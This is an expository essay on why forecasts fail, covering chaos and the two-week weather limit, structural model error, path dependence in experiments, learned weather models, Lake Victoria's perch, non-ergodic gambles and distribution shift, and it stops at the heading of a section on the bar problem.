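In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a chaotic model of three equations. A forecaster can predict it as far ahead as desired by making the initial error small enough. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this may not be true of the atmosphere. He proposed that in some fluids with many scales of motion, two almost identical states become as different as two chosen at random within a finite time, and that reducing the initial error cannot lengthen that time.

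The reason is that small eddies change faster than large storms. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that errors in the position and strength of a cyclone double about every three days, errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside those clouds double faster still. Better measurement confines the error to smaller scales, where it grows faster, so *λ* in the horizon formula rises as *δ* falls.

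Palmer gives a simplified calculation. Suppose that a weather model predicts cyclones seven days ahead, and that its only fault is to treat the air inside each grid box as uniform. Halving the size of the boxes removes some of the error, but errors at the newly included scale grow twice as fast as those at the next scale up, so the gain is three and a half days instead of seven. The next halving gains half as much again. Even with infinitely many halvings, the horizon is only

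7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Lorenz (1972) had this effect in mind in *Predictability*, a talk whose full title asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Popular accounts often omit his opening caution that if one flap can help to produce a tornado, so can all the butterfly's earlier and later flaps. Many writers now use "butterfly effect" for any sensitivity to starting conditions, but *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) reserves the phrase for the finite limit.

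Whether the series has a finite sum depends on how the flow's energy is divided between large and small motions. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) argue this from physical units in *Atmospheric predictability*. Let *k* be the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller motions, and *E*(*k*) the energy at that wavenumber. The only combination of the two with units of time is (*k*³*E*(*k*))^(−1/2), so the time an error takes to spread from one scale to the next should be proportional to it. If *E*(*k*) falls as *k*^(−5/3), as Lorenz assumed for the atmosphere, each halving of scale multiplies that time by 0.63, and the series adds up to 2.7 times its first term. If *E*(*k*) falls as *k*^(−3), every scale adds the same amount of time and the sum is infinite.

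Mathematicians have proved that an idealised two-dimensional fluid has no finite limit on prediction, whatever its energy pattern, which seems to contradict Lorenz. Leung and colleagues reconcile the two results by examining the constant in the proof that bounds error growth. When the energy falls more slowly than *k*^(−3), this constant keeps rising as the model includes smaller scales. It would stop rising only if the model reached the scales at which viscosity smooths the flow, which isn't feasible. For three-dimensional fluids, nobody knows whether the limit is a strict mathematical property of the equations. Palmer notes that this question is connected to one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Problems.

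Lorenz put the limit for predicting the atmosphere at slightly over two weeks, and recent experiments with operational weather models have given similar values. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensembles whose starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths, and they suggest that such large-scale errors often limit forecasts of medium-sized weather systems. Small eddies may therefore not be the main obstacle to forecasts today. Forecasters can still predict some things beyond two weeks, mostly averages over time and the effects of slowly changing parts of the climate.

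### Slightly wrong rules

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that a small mistake in the equations, which they call structural model error, is worse than an imprecise starting state. Their example is an imaginary pond in which the fish population, *r*, is measured each week as a share of the maximum. An apprentice forecaster models it with the logistic map, but the true rule is slightly different. With *u* = *r*(1 − *r*), and after simplifying the formula in the paper, the two rules are

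model: next week's *r* = 4*u*

truth: next week's *r* = 3.92*u* + 0.32*u*²

After one week they never differ by more than 0.005.

Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting populations close to the true one, ran them all under both rules, and counted how many fell into each of 32 equal intervals. The two distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight. The model gave high probabilities to populations that did not occur and low ones to those that did. When they repeated the exercise with 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions, the model's eight-week probabilities agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, the mismatch was about as bad as in the first example.

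They then imagined a casino that set its odds from the model's four-week forecasts, which still looked close to the truth. Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each and followed a mechanical strategy. One always staked a tenth of his money on intervals that the casino gave a probability between a half and one, the next on those between a quarter and a half, and so on. The gamblers knew nothing that the casino didn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least ten times their starting money and two were broke. In runs from the 2,048 different starts, each casino had £1 million in capital. Most went bankrupt within a few rounds, and the last failed after 40.

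The horizon formula accounts for the timing, since an error of 0.005 that doubles every week reaches 0.64 after seven weeks. Structural error is more dangerous because a set of forecasts does not reveal it. If the rules are right and only the start is uncertain, the forecasts spread out as the uncertainty grows, and their distribution still matches the real chances. If the rules are slightly wrong, all the forecasts may move away from the truth together. Frigg and colleagues conclude that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model compromises the probabilities it gives decision-makers. They want modellers to show that their equations are structurally stable, which roughly means that small changes to the equations change the trajectories only a little.

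The philosopher Eric Winsberg and various co-authors have disputed this conclusion in several papers. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that a small change in a model can ruin a forecast, but deny that the fish example shows how often this happens. They prove that adding any bounded function to such a model, with a small enough weight, keeps the one-step error below any chosen limit. Models that count as "close" on this measure therefore include some that soon diverge and others that never do. Every measurement involves small errors, but Nabergall and colleagues see no reason to think that modellers commonly make the particular error in the example.

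They also object to the use of structural stability. A system is structurally unstable if, however small a change to its rules is allowed, at least one such change produces a different overall pattern of trajectories. This definition does not measure how large the resulting errors are or how likely they are to occur. Their example is the solar system, which they describe as structurally unstable although astronomers predict it very well. The standard definition also excludes the logistic map, because it applies only to rules that can be run backwards. In the logistic map, populations of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84, so nobody can tell from 0.84 which came before.

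Frigg and colleagues acknowledged that they had only plausibility arguments, not proofs, for extending their result to other systems. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2022) treats their case as an argument by analogy and looks for differences between the pond and real models that would weaken the analogy. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) respond that these criticisms fail and that structural instability does limit prediction in principle.

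The fish example refutes the assumption that a nearly correct model must give nearly correct forecasts, but finding out how often the assumption fails requires checking the records of particular models. Nabergall and colleagues themselves consider model faults the main source of growing error in weather forecasting. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached the United States in 2012, the European weather centre's ensemble correctly predicted that it would come ashore near New York, while the American ensemble predicted that it would head out to sea. The difference between the two models mattered more than uncertainty about the starting state.

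### Rerunning a market and a population

Copies can also diverge because of accidents along the way, such as which mutation appears first or which customer arrives early. *Path dependence* means that the final outcome depends on such early, often accidental, events. Usually some feedback preserves or amplifies the accident. Unlike historians, who have only one history to study, experimenters have created several parallel histories of a small music market and of a bacterial population.

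*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, describes the Music Lab experiments, in which 14,341 visitors to a website could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The experimenters randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the song and band names. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", whose members also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in no meaningful order. In the second, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight worlds, which made earlier choices more conspicuous.

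A song's share of the downloads varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group, so ordinary differences between groups of visitors could not explain all the variation. In the second experiment, shares varied more between worlds and the most popular songs had a larger lead. In an example that Watts later gave, the song "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. Intrinsic appeal still mattered, since songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere, and those that did worst rarely did well.

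Someone who had watched one of these worlds from beginning to end could have guessed which songs would probably avoid failure in the next, but not which would win. The experiment shows that social influence alone can produce different winners from the same songs and the same kind of audience. It may not show how strong the effect is in the real music business, because its visitors were mostly teenagers, they had never heard of the bands, and there was no advertising.

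The bacterial experiment began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. The populations live in separate flasks under the same conditions. Each day researchers transfer one per cent of each population to fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. The liquid contains a limited amount of glucose, which the bacteria eat, and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples that they can revive later.

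By generation 31,500, only one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability to grow on citrate, and its numbers rose. Blount, Borland and Lenski investigated two possible explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (2008). The ability might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the populations at any time. Alternatively, earlier mutations in this population might have made it possible for a more ordinary mutation to produce the ability.

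Blount and colleagues revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples did produce citrate users, but rarely. They concluded that some preparatory mutation had occurred by about generation 20,000. From then on, this population had a better chance of using citrate than its sister populations, although nobody watching at the time could have seen the difference.

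How rare the innovation is depends on conditions as well as history. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA* (2016), Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, and the crucial mutations took as few as 12 generations. The long delay in Lenski's flasks is therefore evidence about how *E. coli* evolves under his daily feeding routine, not about what it can do in general.

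Other changes were much more repeatable across the twelve populations. All of them came to grow faster than their ancestor, and their cells became larger. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski found in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013) that a simple curve, a power law, described the rise in average fitness over 50,000 generations. Observing one population would have given a good idea of the general course of fitness in the others, but a misleading idea of whether they would evolve the ability to eat citrate.

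### What a set of copies can tell

Although a single copy may mislead, many copies together show how often each outcome occurs. If a share *p* of *N* independent runs end in a certain way, the standard error of that estimate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

If an outcome occurs in 20 per cent of 50 runs, the standard error of that share is about 6 percentage points. Estimating the chance of a rare outcome takes many more runs. One of twelve populations evolved to use citrate, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.2 to 38 per cent for the underlying chance. The same arithmetic applies to any set of independent copies, including separate training runs of one neural network.

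Weather services use this method every day in *ensemble forecasting*. They run the same model many times, typically about 50, from slightly different starting states that all fit the observations. If 40 of the 50 runs produce rain, the forecast chance of rain is about 80 per cent. The spread between the runs also shows how predictable the weather is on that occasion. Palmer illustrates this with Lorenz's 1963 model, whose trajectory circles in one of two regions and sometimes crosses to the other. A group of nearby runs stays together for a long time from some starting points, but soon divides between the two regions from others. The two-week horizon for the weather is likewise an average, and the horizon on a particular day may be longer or shorter.

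An ensemble can support a decision even when none of its members is right in detail. Palmer describes how disaster relief agencies used to wait for a flood or storm before they sent supplies, because single forecasts were too unreliable. Some now weigh the costs and benefits in advance and choose a threshold probability. When the ensemble gives a probability above that threshold, they send food, medicine and shelter before the event.

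However, running a model more often only gives a more precise estimate of what *the model* would do. In the fish pond, a million runs of the wrong rule would still give the wrong odds. Most weather models therefore vary the rules as well as the starting state. They add random terms to the formulas for clouds and other processes too small for the grid, a method first used in a forecasting model in 1999. Random terms of the wrong size or kind would not help, so forecasters also compare their probabilities with events. For instance, they check whether it rains on about 20 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 20 per cent chance. This takes hundreds of similar forecasts, which weather services have but Lenski's flasks do not provide.

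### Learned weather models and the missing butterfly effect

Neural networks trained on past weather have greatly reduced the computing time that ensembles need. The networks run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based models and outperform them on many standard measures. Their success surprised people who had studied forecasting from past data. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that such forecasting would take about 10³⁰ years of records, which assumed a search for a past state that closely matched the present one. The networks can learn from about 40 years of data because they fit a general rule for how one state leads to the next and can apply what happened in one region to another.

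An ensemble of such models is informative only if the differences between its members grow as they would in the atmosphere. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested this by reducing the usual starting error a thousandfold. In a physics-based model, the tiny differences grew very fast, as Lorenz's 1969 theory predicts. Pangu-Weather, a learned model, lacked this rapid growth. Palmer suggested that the growth never appears in the training data because the weather centres' estimates of the starting state already contain almost the largest possible errors at small scales. In a 2026 follow-up, Selz and Craig found the same deficiency in learned models of several other designs.

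This deficiency affects what learned models can show about the limits of prediction. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) searched in hindsight for starting states from which the learned model GraphCast would best reproduce the weather that followed. The adjusted states reduced its ten-day error by 86 per cent on average, and its forecasts remained skilful for more than 30 days. Vonich and Hakim took this as a challenge to the two-week limit. But the same starting states reduced Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21 per cent, which implies that the adjustments had partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults. A model in which tiny errors grow too slowly is also a poor test of the two-week limit, because that limit depends on their rapid growth.

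Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing growth to coarse-graining of the training data. They tested this on a simplified model of the atmosphere, also by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of identical design on different versions of the model's history. These versions included either the slow variables alone or both kinds, and successive states were one, five or ten simulator time steps apart.

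The networks with the most complete data reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the networks with the coarsest data. The coarse networks' Lyapunov exponent was about one-eighth of the simulated system's, so by the horizon formula a given starting error takes about eight times as long to reach the same size. These networks had learned the average effect of the fast variables but not the errors that those variables pass to the slow ones.

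Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in a real forecasting system, Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks that advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. As the interval shrank, the growth of small errors became more like that in a physics-based model, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, down from 9.3. This evidence is less clear than that from the simplified atmosphere. The one-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day, which gives its own mistakes more chances to accumulate, and it produced small-scale variation that was barely present in its training data. In the simplified atmosphere, networks that were never given the fast variables largely kept the coarse behaviour even at the shortest interval, so the number of steps alone does not explain the result.

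Newer learned models generate ensembles by design. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of them with the European centre's physics-based ensemble. They ran 50 five-day forecasts with each model from a single date in June 2021 and measured how far the winds in different forecasts diverged. In all four models the differences spread from smaller to larger scales, as they should. But at scales of about 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network, began with less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's spread and did not catch up. The other three models began with about as much spread at that scale as the weather allows, so the comparison could not show whether they would amplify a much smaller error there. It is also unclear how typical the results are, because all the forecasts started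 from the same date.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that differences grew at similar rates in learned and physics-based models when the starting errors were as large as those in ordinary forecasts. The missing growth is therefore a smaller problem for next week's forecast than for using a learned model to estimate how much further ahead people could forecast with better observations.

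## Open boundaries and processes that do not repeat

Small errors and accidents can ruin a forecast even when the forecaster knows everything the system contains. Weather forecasters know that tomorrow's atmosphere will consist of the same gases as today's, and Lenski's bacteria get the same food every day. Lakes, economies and cities are less contained. Their changes spread into neighbouring systems and return in another form, and new things occasionally appear in them. A model that omits these exchanges and additions can fail no matter how precisely its user measures the starting state.

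### The Nile perch in Lake Victoria

Chu, Strand and Fjelland, in *Theories of Complexity* (2003), examine a failure of this kind in Lake Victoria. Their account mostly follows a 1997 book by Tijs Goldschmidt. The lake once held more than 300 species of cichlid, small fish that made up about 80 per cent of its biomass. These closely related species had evolved many different ways of life, perhaps within the last 15,000 years. Some ate insect larvae, some ate detritus (dead organic matter), and others ate the scales of other fish. But cichlids are bony and hard to export, so people introduced the Nile perch, a larger and more valuable fish.

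Ecologists expected the perch to multiply and wipe out the cichlids, which had never had to cope with a large predator. The perch would then run out of food and die off too, leaving an impoverished lake and no fishery. The perch did multiply, and they drove the cichlids to the edge of extinction. But they didn't starve, and their numbers settled at a level the lake could sustain.

The perch survived because they found other food. After the detritus-eating cichlids disappeared, a freshwater prawn that had been rare took over their food supply and became very common, and the perch began to eat prawns. The dagaa, a native sardine, also moved into niches that cichlids had left. Chu and colleagues stress that the prawn and the dagaa not only benefited from the loss of a competitor but also adapted to food they had previously neglected. A model with only perch and cichlids would have correctly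 predicted the decline of the cichlids but not the survival of the perch.

The effects also reached people on shore. Cichlids had been a cheap source of protein in one of the poorest regions of the world. Perch cost too much for most local people and do not keep well when dried in the sun. Companies from outside the region caught most of the perch, and factories processed them for export to Europe and the Middle East. Local fishermen earned more from the perch they sold, but other people lost an important food. Some cichlids had also eaten mosquito larvae, and after they disappeared the number of mosquitoes rose sharply. At times the wind blew ashore clouds of insects so dense that people found it hard to breathe. The export trade also led to more fishing, which changed the lake again.

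This is a single case, told with hindsight and largely from one book. Chu and colleagues offer some of its causal links only as possibilities, such as poorer diets affecting public health and, through it, feeding back into the economy. The forecast's failure does not depend on those links. Although the ecologists were right about the cichlids, they were wrong about the perch because they did not foresee what it would eat next.

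### Radical openness and contextuality

A modeler has to divide the world into a system and its surroundings. Chu and colleagues call a model *nearly closed* if the surroundings appear in it only as inputs and outputs. Sunlight is a suitable input for a model of the lake, because nothing that happens in the lake affects the sun. Fishing is harder to treat as an input, because the perch attracted companies with large boats, the companies changed the number of perch, and both changed what people around the lake did for a living.

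Chu and colleagues call this kind of two-way change *radical openness*. The word "radical" distinguishes it from what physicists usually mean by openness. A heated vessel that gains energy at a known rate is an open system in thermodynamics, but nearly closed in Chu and colleagues' sense.

*Contextuality* means that a part of one system also plays causal roles in other systems. A cichlid was prey for the perch, but it was also a competitor of the prawn, a predator of mosquito larvae and food for people. An economist who modelled the perch only as a resource for export would have missed the harm that arose through the cichlid's other roles. Chu and colleagues regard contextuality in radically open systems as a major source of unforeseen side effects, because changing a thing for the sake of one role also changes it in its other roles.

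Radical openness and contextuality can occur separately. A pendulum shielded from every outside influence is not radically open, but it still has a colour and a chemical composition as well as a length and a mass. A physicist can ignore the colour because it does not affect the swing. Contextuality that a modeller can safely ignore in this way is *reducible*. Radical openness is reducible if the modeller can find a boundary across which fixed inputs and outputs are accurate enough for the question. In Lake Victoria, both were irreducible over the relevant years.

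### Where to draw the boundary

The obvious remedy is to put the missing factor into the model. A simple fisheries model shows what this achieves. Let *P* be the number of perch and *g*(*P*) their natural increase in a year. If the yearly catch is a fixed output, *c*, then

next year's *P* = *P* + *g*(*P*) − *c*

If profits attract more boats, *c* will not stay fixed. The modeller can add the number of boats, *B*, and replace *c* with *q*·*B*·*P*, where *q* is the share of the perch that one boat catches in a year. A second equation makes *B* rise when a boat's catch sells for more than it costs to catch. The system now includes the fleet, but the model needs a price for perch, which depends on what European shoppers will pay and on the supply of other fish. The modeller could add a fish market, but would then need figures for incomes and freight costs.

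Chu and colleagues argue that expanding a modeled system to include part of its surroundings always creates a new boundary, so the larger system is radically open as well. Only a model of the whole world would have no surroundings, and nobody can build one.

This regress shows that no boundary is perfect, but some may be good enough. If outside influences weaken with distance, each enlargement removes some of the error, and the modeller can stop when the remainder is too small to matter. A small rise in freight costs, for example, might change next year's catch too little for anyone to notice. The regress is a serious obstacle when some distant influences can be as strong as near ones and nobody can tell beforehand which ones. Chu and colleagues accept part of this reply. They list Lake Victoria's ecology among the things agent-based models can represent, provided that its openness and contextuality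 are reducible. But they also cite the lake as an example of what no current method can handle when the question is the overall effect of an intervention.

By the time of his 2011 paper in *Complexity*, Chu defined complexity as the difficulty of finding a suitable model, and he attributed that difficulty to the modeller's purpose. For example, biologists can describe a gene's activity with one differential equation, and such models are often useful. But a model that included all the chemical interactions of the molecules that read the gene would strain anyone's technical ability.

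His best example is walking on two legs. To explain why it evolved in humans, a biologist would have to decide which of its many effects to include. Changes in the hips affect childbirth, free hands affect hunting, and an upright posture changes how much sun the body catches. Nobody knows which of these mattered, and no experiment can rerun human evolution to find out. Other researchers have used simulated evolution to produce control systems that make robots walk upright. They succeeded because they could define the task narrowly and test the result, but their work is little help in explaining how human ancestors came to walk upright.

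On Chu's later view, the lesson of Lake Victoria applies less widely, because many systems are nearly closed for a given question and period. A forecaster can treat the fleet, the price and the diet of the perch as fixed when predicting next week's catch, but not when predicting what a new predator will do over thirty years. Similarly, a chemist may correctly predict how a drug binds to its target in a test tube, but its side effects may still surprise a doctor, because a living body contains many other things the drug can act on.

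Chu goes too far, however, when he concludes that only the purpose is complex and not the system. If two forecasters both want to predict the population of every species ten years from now, the one with a sealed aquarium has an easier task than the one with Lake Victoria. Their purpose is the same, so it cannot explain the difference.

### Possibilities that nobody can list

The prawns were already in the lake, and an ecologist could have added them to a model without any new concept if someone had suggested it. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that evolution also produces possibilities that nobody could have listed. They develop the idea of the "adjacent possible", which Beckage and colleagues applied to ecosystems.

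Before physicists can write an equation of motion, they need a *phase space*, the set of all states the system could be in. For a planet, this set contains every combination of position and momentum. Longo and colleagues argue that biologists cannot define such a set for evolution, because the quantities that matter are functions such as hearing or floating, and a function comes into existence only with the organisms that have it.

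The swim bladder, which fish use to control their buoyancy, evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Water got into some of these lungs, and a sac that held both air and water could then evolve into an organ for staying at a certain depth. Once the organ existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside it. Natural selection had favoured the bladder because it helped fish to float, not because worms could live in it. Longo and colleagues therefore write that the bladder *enables* the worm to evolve but does not cause it to. The bones of the middle ear similarly evolved from jaw bones of early vertebrates.

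Longo and colleagues then ask whether anyone could name all the new uses that evolution might find for parts of the human body in the next three million years. To do so, one would have to know every environment in which people's descendants might live and every feature that might help them there. One would also need a way to know that the list was complete. They conclude that no algorithm could produce the list, and that no law determines the course of evolution the way Newton's laws determine an orbit.

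Longo and colleagues support this conclusion with examples, not with a proof. A list of every physical possibility would not contain the functions that a biologist wants to predict. With 20 kinds of amino acid, there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. A program could print all their sequences if it had enough time, but a biologist can't tell from a protein's sequence what use it will have in an organism that does not exist yet. Longo and colleagues also calculate that making all these proteins would take more than 10³⁹ lifetimes of the universe, even if every particle did nothing else.

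Abbott's *Emergence Explained* describes a practical version of this problem for computer modellers. A plant under attack from insects may evolve bark, and later a poison. A simulated plant can do this only if the modeller has included enough of its biochemistry, and nobody knows in advance how much is enough. Geckos climb walls using weak attractions between molecules, which few people would think to include in a model of lizards. A security model may show that nobody can break the encryption on a telephone line, yet a spy can send a coded message by varying how often he calls. Abbott also describes a second difficulty, which arises even when the model includes the relevant details. A model may include the fact that an airliner full of fuel explodes when it crashes, but the simulated terrorists will not use one as a bomb unless somebody gave them a way to detect such possibilities.

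Simulations can still surprise the people who write them. In Tierra, an artificial world that Thomas Ray designed, small computer programs copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for processor time. Parasites evolved that used other programs' code to reproduce, then hosts that were immune, and then parasites of the parasites. But each run reached a plateau after which nothing interesting appeared, even though the programming language could express any algorithm. Chu suspects, but did not test, that the programs had too few roles. In nature, a change in an animal's hips may affect how it gives birth and keeps cool, whereas in Tierra a change that made a program copy itself faster affected little else and so created no new niches.

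A forecaster may not need a list of all the states a system could enter. Physicists can model a gas in which the number of particles varies, even though this changes the size of the phase space, because they know what each new particle will be like. In biology, too, a coarse description sometimes covers cases that nobody could have named in advance. The fitness of Lenski's bacteria followed a simple curve, although nobody could have predicted the mutations behind it. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes independently, so the general form of a solution may be easier to foresee than its history. The species in a lake, including any new ones, cannot use more energy than enters it.

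Longo and colleagues discuss the gas and regard it as different from evolution, because a new particle belongs to a known kind and a new function does not. This is a good reply to anyone who wants equations for every biological function, but a weaker one to someone who wants to predict only a total or a bound. A coarse description will cover something new if the new thing affects the coarse quantity in the same way as the things it replaces. A model in which perch ate "any animal of a suitable size" would have allowed for the perch's survival without mentioning prawns. But it would not have predicted the mosquitoes, and the modeller would have had to choose that category rather than "cichlids" before knowing why it mattered.

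### One long history and many possible histories

Longo and colleagues also describe the universe as non-ergodic above the level of atoms, meaning that it will never visit most of its possible states. Several critics of prediction rely on this term, and it is easy to draw too much from it. A process is *ergodic* if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. For a quantity *X* that changes with time *t*, this means that

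(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*] as *T* → ∞

The left side is the average along one history of length *T*, and E[*X*] is the average across all histories. Throwing a die is ergodic. The average of a thousand throws of one die will be close to 3.5, and so will the average of a thousand dice each thrown once.

The idea comes from nineteenth-century physics. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) explains that Boltzmann and Maxwell wanted averages over time but assumed they could use averages over many copies of a system instead. This was reasonable because they studied systems in equilibrium, which fluctuate around a stable level. A person's wealth usually grows or shrinks, so the assumption does not apply to it.

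A gamble that the physicist Ole Peters has made well known shows how far apart the two averages can be. A player tosses a fair coin repeatedly. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. On average, one round multiplies wealth by

(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05

which is a gain of 5 per cent. But over a long time a player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, which is a loss of about 5 per cent.

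After two rounds, a player who started with £1 has £2.25, 90p, 90p or 36p, each with a probability of one quarter. The mean is just over £1.10, although three players out of four have lost money. The gap then widens:

| Rounds | Mean wealth (start = 1) | Typical (median) wealth | Players who are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 100 | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |

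*Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) notes that a few very lucky players account for the high mean, while almost everyone else ends up with next to nothing. After 100 rounds, more than half of the mean comes from the roughly one player in 62,000 who threw at least 71 heads. A simulation of a thousand players would probably include none of them and give a mean far below 131.

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, quote a textbook that advises people to repeat any game with a favourable expected value, because their money is bound to increase eventually. Following that advice in this gamble would ruin most people. The mean is still the right figure for some purposes. If a large group pooled its money after every round and shared it equally, each member's wealth would grow by nearly 5 per cent a round. A forecaster therefore has to know whether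 the question concerns a group that shares its gains and losses or one person who lives through a single history.

How the gamble repeats also matters. Suppose heads always adds 50p and tails always subtracts 40p, however much the player has, and players may go into debt. The mean gain is then 5p a round, and each player's own average gain approaches the same figure in the long run. After 100 rounds, the mean gain and the typical player's gain are both £5.

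### Non-ergodic but fully modelled

Nothing about the multiplying gamble is mysterious. After *t* rounds, the probability that a player has thrown *w* heads is C(*t*, *w*)/2^*t*, where C is the binomial coefficient, and the player's wealth is then

starting wealth × 1.5^*w* × 0.6^(*t* − *w*)

This gives the exact probability of every outcome. For example, about 96 per cent of players will end 100 rounds with between 0.0000005 and 49 times their stake. The range is wide, but the forecast is correct, and no method could improve on it without knowing the tosses.

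One can even find an ergodic quantity inside the non-ergodic process. Peters and Gell-Mann take the logarithm of wealth, so that each toss adds a number instead of multiplying by one. The average amount added per round approaches the same value for every player:

½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053

They propose that people should judge gambles by such growth rates rather than by expected wealth or a utility function that represents how much they value money. Economists have disputed this as a theory of how people should or do decide, but the dispute does not affect the arithmetic of the gamble.

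Non-ergodicity does not prove that a process is unpredictable, as Longo and colleagues accept for physical systems. When a molten material cools into glass, it gets stuck in one of many possible arrangements, depending on its history. This process is not ergodic, but physicists can describe all the arrangements with the same set of quantities.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use Peters's gamble in their case against human-level AI, but they add that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. This caveat is reasonable, because the rules of the gamble are given and never change, whereas nobody has the rules for a lake or a conversation. But then the obstacle to prediction is that people do not know the rules, or that the rules change. Non-ergodicity would make prediction harder in such a system, because one history would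 be a poor guide to the others, but it would not by itself make prediction impossible.

### When the process behind the data changes

Changing rules are a problem for any model that people fit to past data. Suppose that a model *f* predicts an outcome *y* from some information *x*. Its average error on *n* past cases is

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where ℓ measures the size of each mistake. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the share of wrong answers. The modeller hopes that the figure will be close to the error on future cases, and statistical theory supports the hope under certain conditions. If the past cases are independent, come from the same probability distribution as the future ones, and played no part in fitting the model, then with 95 per cent confidence the true error rate is no more than

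√(ln 20 / (2*n*))

above the observed one. With 10,000 cases, this margin is about 1.2 percentage points.

*Distribution shift* means future cases come from a different distribution than past ones. The margin above then no longer applies, and collecting more past cases does not help, because they only make the estimate of error under the old conditions more precise.

Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. A model that predicts whether a road will be passable might be wrong on 0.5 per cent of ordinary days and 50 per cent of flood days. If floods occur on 1 per cent of days, the overall error rate is only about 1 per cent. If the climate changes and floods occur on 30 per cent of days, the error rate rises to about 15 per cent, although neither the model nor the effect of a flood has changed. A condition absent from the past data does not affect the average, so a model could have a perfect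 record and still be wrong every time that condition occurs.

In other cases the relation between *x* and *y* changes. When perch in Lake Victoria ate mainly cichlids, a fall in cichlids meant less food for the perch. After the perch switched to prawns, the perch population could be large even when cichlids were just as scarce. A model fitted to the earlier years would have been wrong about the later ones, even with an accurate count of cichlids.

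A guarantee is still possible if the change has a known limit. Let *d* be the largest difference between any event's probability under the old process and its probability under the new one. The error rate can then rise by at most *d*. In the road example, *d* is 0.29, so the limit is 29 percentage points, and the error rate rose by about 14. Past data alone cannot determine *d*, because *d* also depends on the future process, which nobody has sampled yet. The value of *d* has to come from knowledge of the process, such as a physical law or a biological limit on how fast a population can grow.

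Landgrebe and Smith treat distribution shift as a consequence of non-ergodicity, but each can occur without the other. In Peters's gamble, wealth is non-ergodic, but the coin stays the same, so someone who had estimated its two multipliers and their probabilities from past tosses could use those estimates indefinitely. A river's flow might be ergodic over ten thousand years, but an engineer whose records cover only thirty dry years could still be surprised by later flows.

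They also claim that nobody can ever sample human behaviour adequately, because people and their environment are complex systems whose distribution always differs from the one in the data. Even if this is true, a model may still work without a guarantee. The learned weather models can apply patterns from one region to another because air obeys the same physics in both. A model's success depends on whether the relation it uses still holds after the change, which varies from case to case.

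People can also watch for a shift and refit the model when they find one, but how well this works depends on how quickly new cases arrive. They need about 800 new cases to distinguish an error rate of 2 per cent from the expected 1 per cent by two standard errors. A service that makes thousands of predictions a day can collect these in less than a day, but a fisheries scientist who counts the perch in a lake once a year would need about 800 years.

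## Systems that learn and respond to predictions

People read forecasts and act on them, so a published forecast can help cause or prevent an outcome. The perch in Lake Victoria, by contrast, would have switched to prawns whatever ecologists had published about them. Many of the people who read forecasts are also trying to forecast what the others will do.

### The bar problem

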